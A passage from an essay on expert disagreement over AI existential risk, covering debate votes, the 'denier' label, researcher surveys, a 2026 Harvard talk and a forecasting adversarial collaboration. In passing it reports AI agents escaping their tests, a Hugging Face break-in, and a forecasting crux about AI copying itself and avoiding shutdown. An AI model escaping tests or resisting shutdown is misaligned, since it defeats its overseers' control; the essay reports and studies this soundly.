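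The three-point fall is only the net change. If 10 percent of the audience had moved towards the motion and 13 percent away from it, support would have fallen by the same amount. The voting system also broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. The recording of the debate gives 61 percent instead of 64. Neither figure suggests a large swing, but the vote can't establish who persuaded whom.

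The format also made it hard to see where the speakers disagreed. Each had six minutes for an opening statement and a short rebuttal, and then all four shared about 40 minutes of discussion. LeCun and Mitchell both opposed the motion, but LeCun expected superhuman AI and thought people would make it docile, while Mitchell expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, which could be true even if the motion was true. A vote against the motion could have meant agreement with any of these claims.

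Even a careful listener could misunderstand a claim. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, recorded Bengio as putting the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10 to 50 percent. Bengio wrote to correct him, explaining that the figure was an estimate of the chance of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### Insults, motives and the word "denial"

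In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, lists names that sceptics have used for safety advocates and their concerns, including "crypto-religious", "technophobic" and "nerd Apocalypse". Advocates can be condescending too, as LeCun felt Russell was in his remark to *Vanity Fair*.

Suspicion about motives does more damage, because it gives each side a reason not to answer the other. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers' financial interests with those of the tobacco and oil companies that denied the harm their products did. LeCun accuses safety-minded companies of trying to capture their regulators. In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy say they will "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has an ulterior motive.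 The later position is easier to defend, because they have no direct way of knowing the sceptics' motives.

Yampolskiy also likens some doubts about AI risk to climate change denial. He adapts a definition of climate denial to describe an AI risk denier as someone who dismisses or doubts the scientific consensus without good reason. He applies "denier" most firmly to people who reject the dangers of existing systems. He accepts "scepticism" as the fairer term for doubts about superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He also describes sceptics as smart, ethical people. The 2023 survey distinguishes sceptics from deniers in much the same way, but it then sorts both groups' objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that they are all mistaken.

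The comparison with climate science has a further weakness. Climate scientists can check their theories against more than a century of temperature records. The consensus Yampolskiy has in mind is mainly that of the AI safety community, which people tend to join because they are already worried.

That community also agrees less than outsiders may think. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven at least partly accepted the usual story of a misaligned AI system taking over, and two explicitly rejected it. Several criticised their own field for relying too much on theory, keeping to itself or putting people off with extreme views. All 17 took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which includes some of the most pessimistic researchers, was available.

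Pinker's example shows why the label "denier" is unhelpful. Yampolskiy complains that people listen to psychologists on AI safety when they would listen only to specialists on cancer. Pinker is a psychologist, but his argument is about how engineers design and test machines, and calling him a denier would not answer it. The label would fit someone who claimed that AI agents never escape from their tests, since several companies have now documented such escapes. LeCun does not claim this; he accepts that the Hugging Face break-in happened and disputes what follows from it.

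### Do sceptics know the arguments?

If the dispute came from ignorance, it should shrink as people learn more. In February and March 2022, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to Gates's *Interviews*, 92 came from a random selection of people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and the other five were recommended. Gates presented standard arguments for AI risk and asked for reactions. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51 percent reported that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is a large effect for a single conversation, though it is self-reported.

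Severin Field later used a language model to help identify the most common objections in 42 of the transcripts. Many of the researchers thought that AGI was too far away to worry about, that existing methods could not produce it, that AI would remain a tool without goals of its own, or that people could always turn it off. Gates's interviewees raised these objections before ChatGPT appeared, and the first has become less plausible since.

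Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned the objections into statements and asked other experts whether they agreed. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and about 10 percent responded. Of the 111 participants, roughly two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent worked on AI safety. Many barely knew the basic concepts of safety research:

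| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it fairly well or well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising AI that is more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

Most of these experts didn't know the idea at the centre of the 2019 debate, at least by name. Those who knew more were somewhat more worried. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises.

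The evidence for that is modest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers (0.23 squared is about 0.05). The cause could also run the other way, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. About ten participants worked on safety for a living. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the others, as the selection argument predicts.

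People can also grasp an idea without knowing what specialists call it. Few participants knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. The most worried participants had gaps in their knowledge too, and were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts.

Field then gave each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings about technology, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that avoided extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the shift could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading evidently changes opinions less than an hour with an interviewer who can respond to objections.

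### A talk at Harvard in 2026

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University on March 11, 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered a moderator's counterarguments for 35 and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded.

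The median answer rose from about 50 to about 70 percent, but the shift depended on how much people already knew:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

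Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates most after the talk, which fits Field's suggestion that unfamiliarity matters. But before the talk, their estimates were much the same as those of people who knew the arguments well. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, the newcomers should have started out less worried.

The audience was also unusual. People had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and their starting median was ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and no sceptic shared the stage. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people. The moderator had asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing, and Kestin and Soares suggest that this point may have influenced experts more.

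### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a much longer test. In its first tournament, in 2022, superforecasters (generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and specialists in various risks discussed threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views. Critics wondered whether the participants had spent too little time on AI or had never met anyone who could explain the danger well.

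The institute therefore organised a smaller project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, described it in March 2024. The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. During the calls, they had to summarise each other's views and look for questions that might change their minds.

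At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. Eight weeks later, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent, so the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Six concerned participants had lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to the attention governments and the public were giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

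By then, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments could no longer explain the gap. The result may exaggerate how stubborn most people are, since the researchers had picked participants who disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had also recommended many of the concerned participants.

### What would change their minds

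Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change people's forecasts. A useful crux needs an answer that is both reasonably likely and important. The researchers give the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that some event happens by 2030. The sceptic would move to 3.37 percent if it did and 0.41 percent if it didn't, and these average out at today's forecast:

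0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 ≈ 1.

The event would more than triple this sceptic's estimate and still leave it far below 20 percent.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by about 1.2 points. Other questions would push the groups in different directions:

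| If this happened by 2030 | Concerned participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators found these dangerous abilities | 8 more worried, 3 less | 9 more worried, 2 unchanged |
| AI caused escalating warning shots | 3 more worried, 4 less | 8 more worried, 2 less, 1 unchanged |
| Governments regulated AI | 11 less worried | 6 less worried, 5 unchanged |

Warning shots would reassure some concerned participants, presumably because they might prompt people to act. They would alarm most sceptics by confirming a danger that had been theoretical. An accident can therefore bring the two sides closer, though LeCun's response to the Hugging Face break-in shows that it doesn't always.

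The participants disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction and how hard it would be to kill everyone. They also disagreed about whether society would respond adequately, which repeats the dispute over safeguards. Sceptics expected developers to test critical systems rigorously and governments to regulate them. Concerned participants replied that regulation usually follows an accident and that incentives discourage caution. One sceptic found it paradoxical that his forecast was low partly because safety researchers were worried enough to work on the problem, while he suspected that their forecasts were high partly because people like him were not worried enough to do so.

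In one call, a sceptic with the alias Blake suggested that the LeCun–Russell debate might be a crux of his disagreement with his partner, Wesley. LeCun believed developers could add adequate safeguards to existing kinds of AI, while Russell believed they had to build different systems. Wesley thought both men were wrong. He asked whether Blake believed that current safeguards worked or that people would invent better ones in time. Blake answered that current ones didn't look sufficient and that he didn't know about the future. He expected the effort to be "haphazard and partially effective", yet he put the risk at about one in a thousand.

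Wesley couldn't see how these answers fitted together. Blake believed that the world is complicated, that many things could prevent a catastrophe and that humanity has proved hard to destroy. Wesley thought that most possible outcomes of an unpredictable future would leave no humans alive, so complexity was not reassuring. More information about safeguards would not have settled the disagreement, because Blake's confidence did not depend on them. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern more widely. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while concerned participants started from the fact that many animals died out after a more intelligent species arrived.

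Neither side has yet earned more trust by predicting better. By mid-2025, 38 questions from the 2022 tournament had known answers. Specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI's progress.

### Discussions that narrowed the gap

Long conversations did not bring the forecasts together, but they revealed agreement that a short debate would have hidden. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at most economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90 percent and the concerned group's was 88 percent. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or well-being, the medians were 30 percent for the sceptics and 40 percent for the concerned group. Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to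 displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

Some sceptics also considered their own forecasts alarmingly high. One wrote that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25 percent chance. People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree about policy. In Field's survey, 43 percent of experts thought that catastrophic risks from AI were generally overstated, but 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only 17 percent agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

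Similar projects in other fields have had mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theories, but they often learned when each theory held.

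The 2019 thread made progress of this kind when Zador accepted much of Bengio's summary of the dispute. He did so in writing, with time to qualify his answer and no audience waiting to vote. They still disagreed, but about a more precise question than whether developers are stupid.
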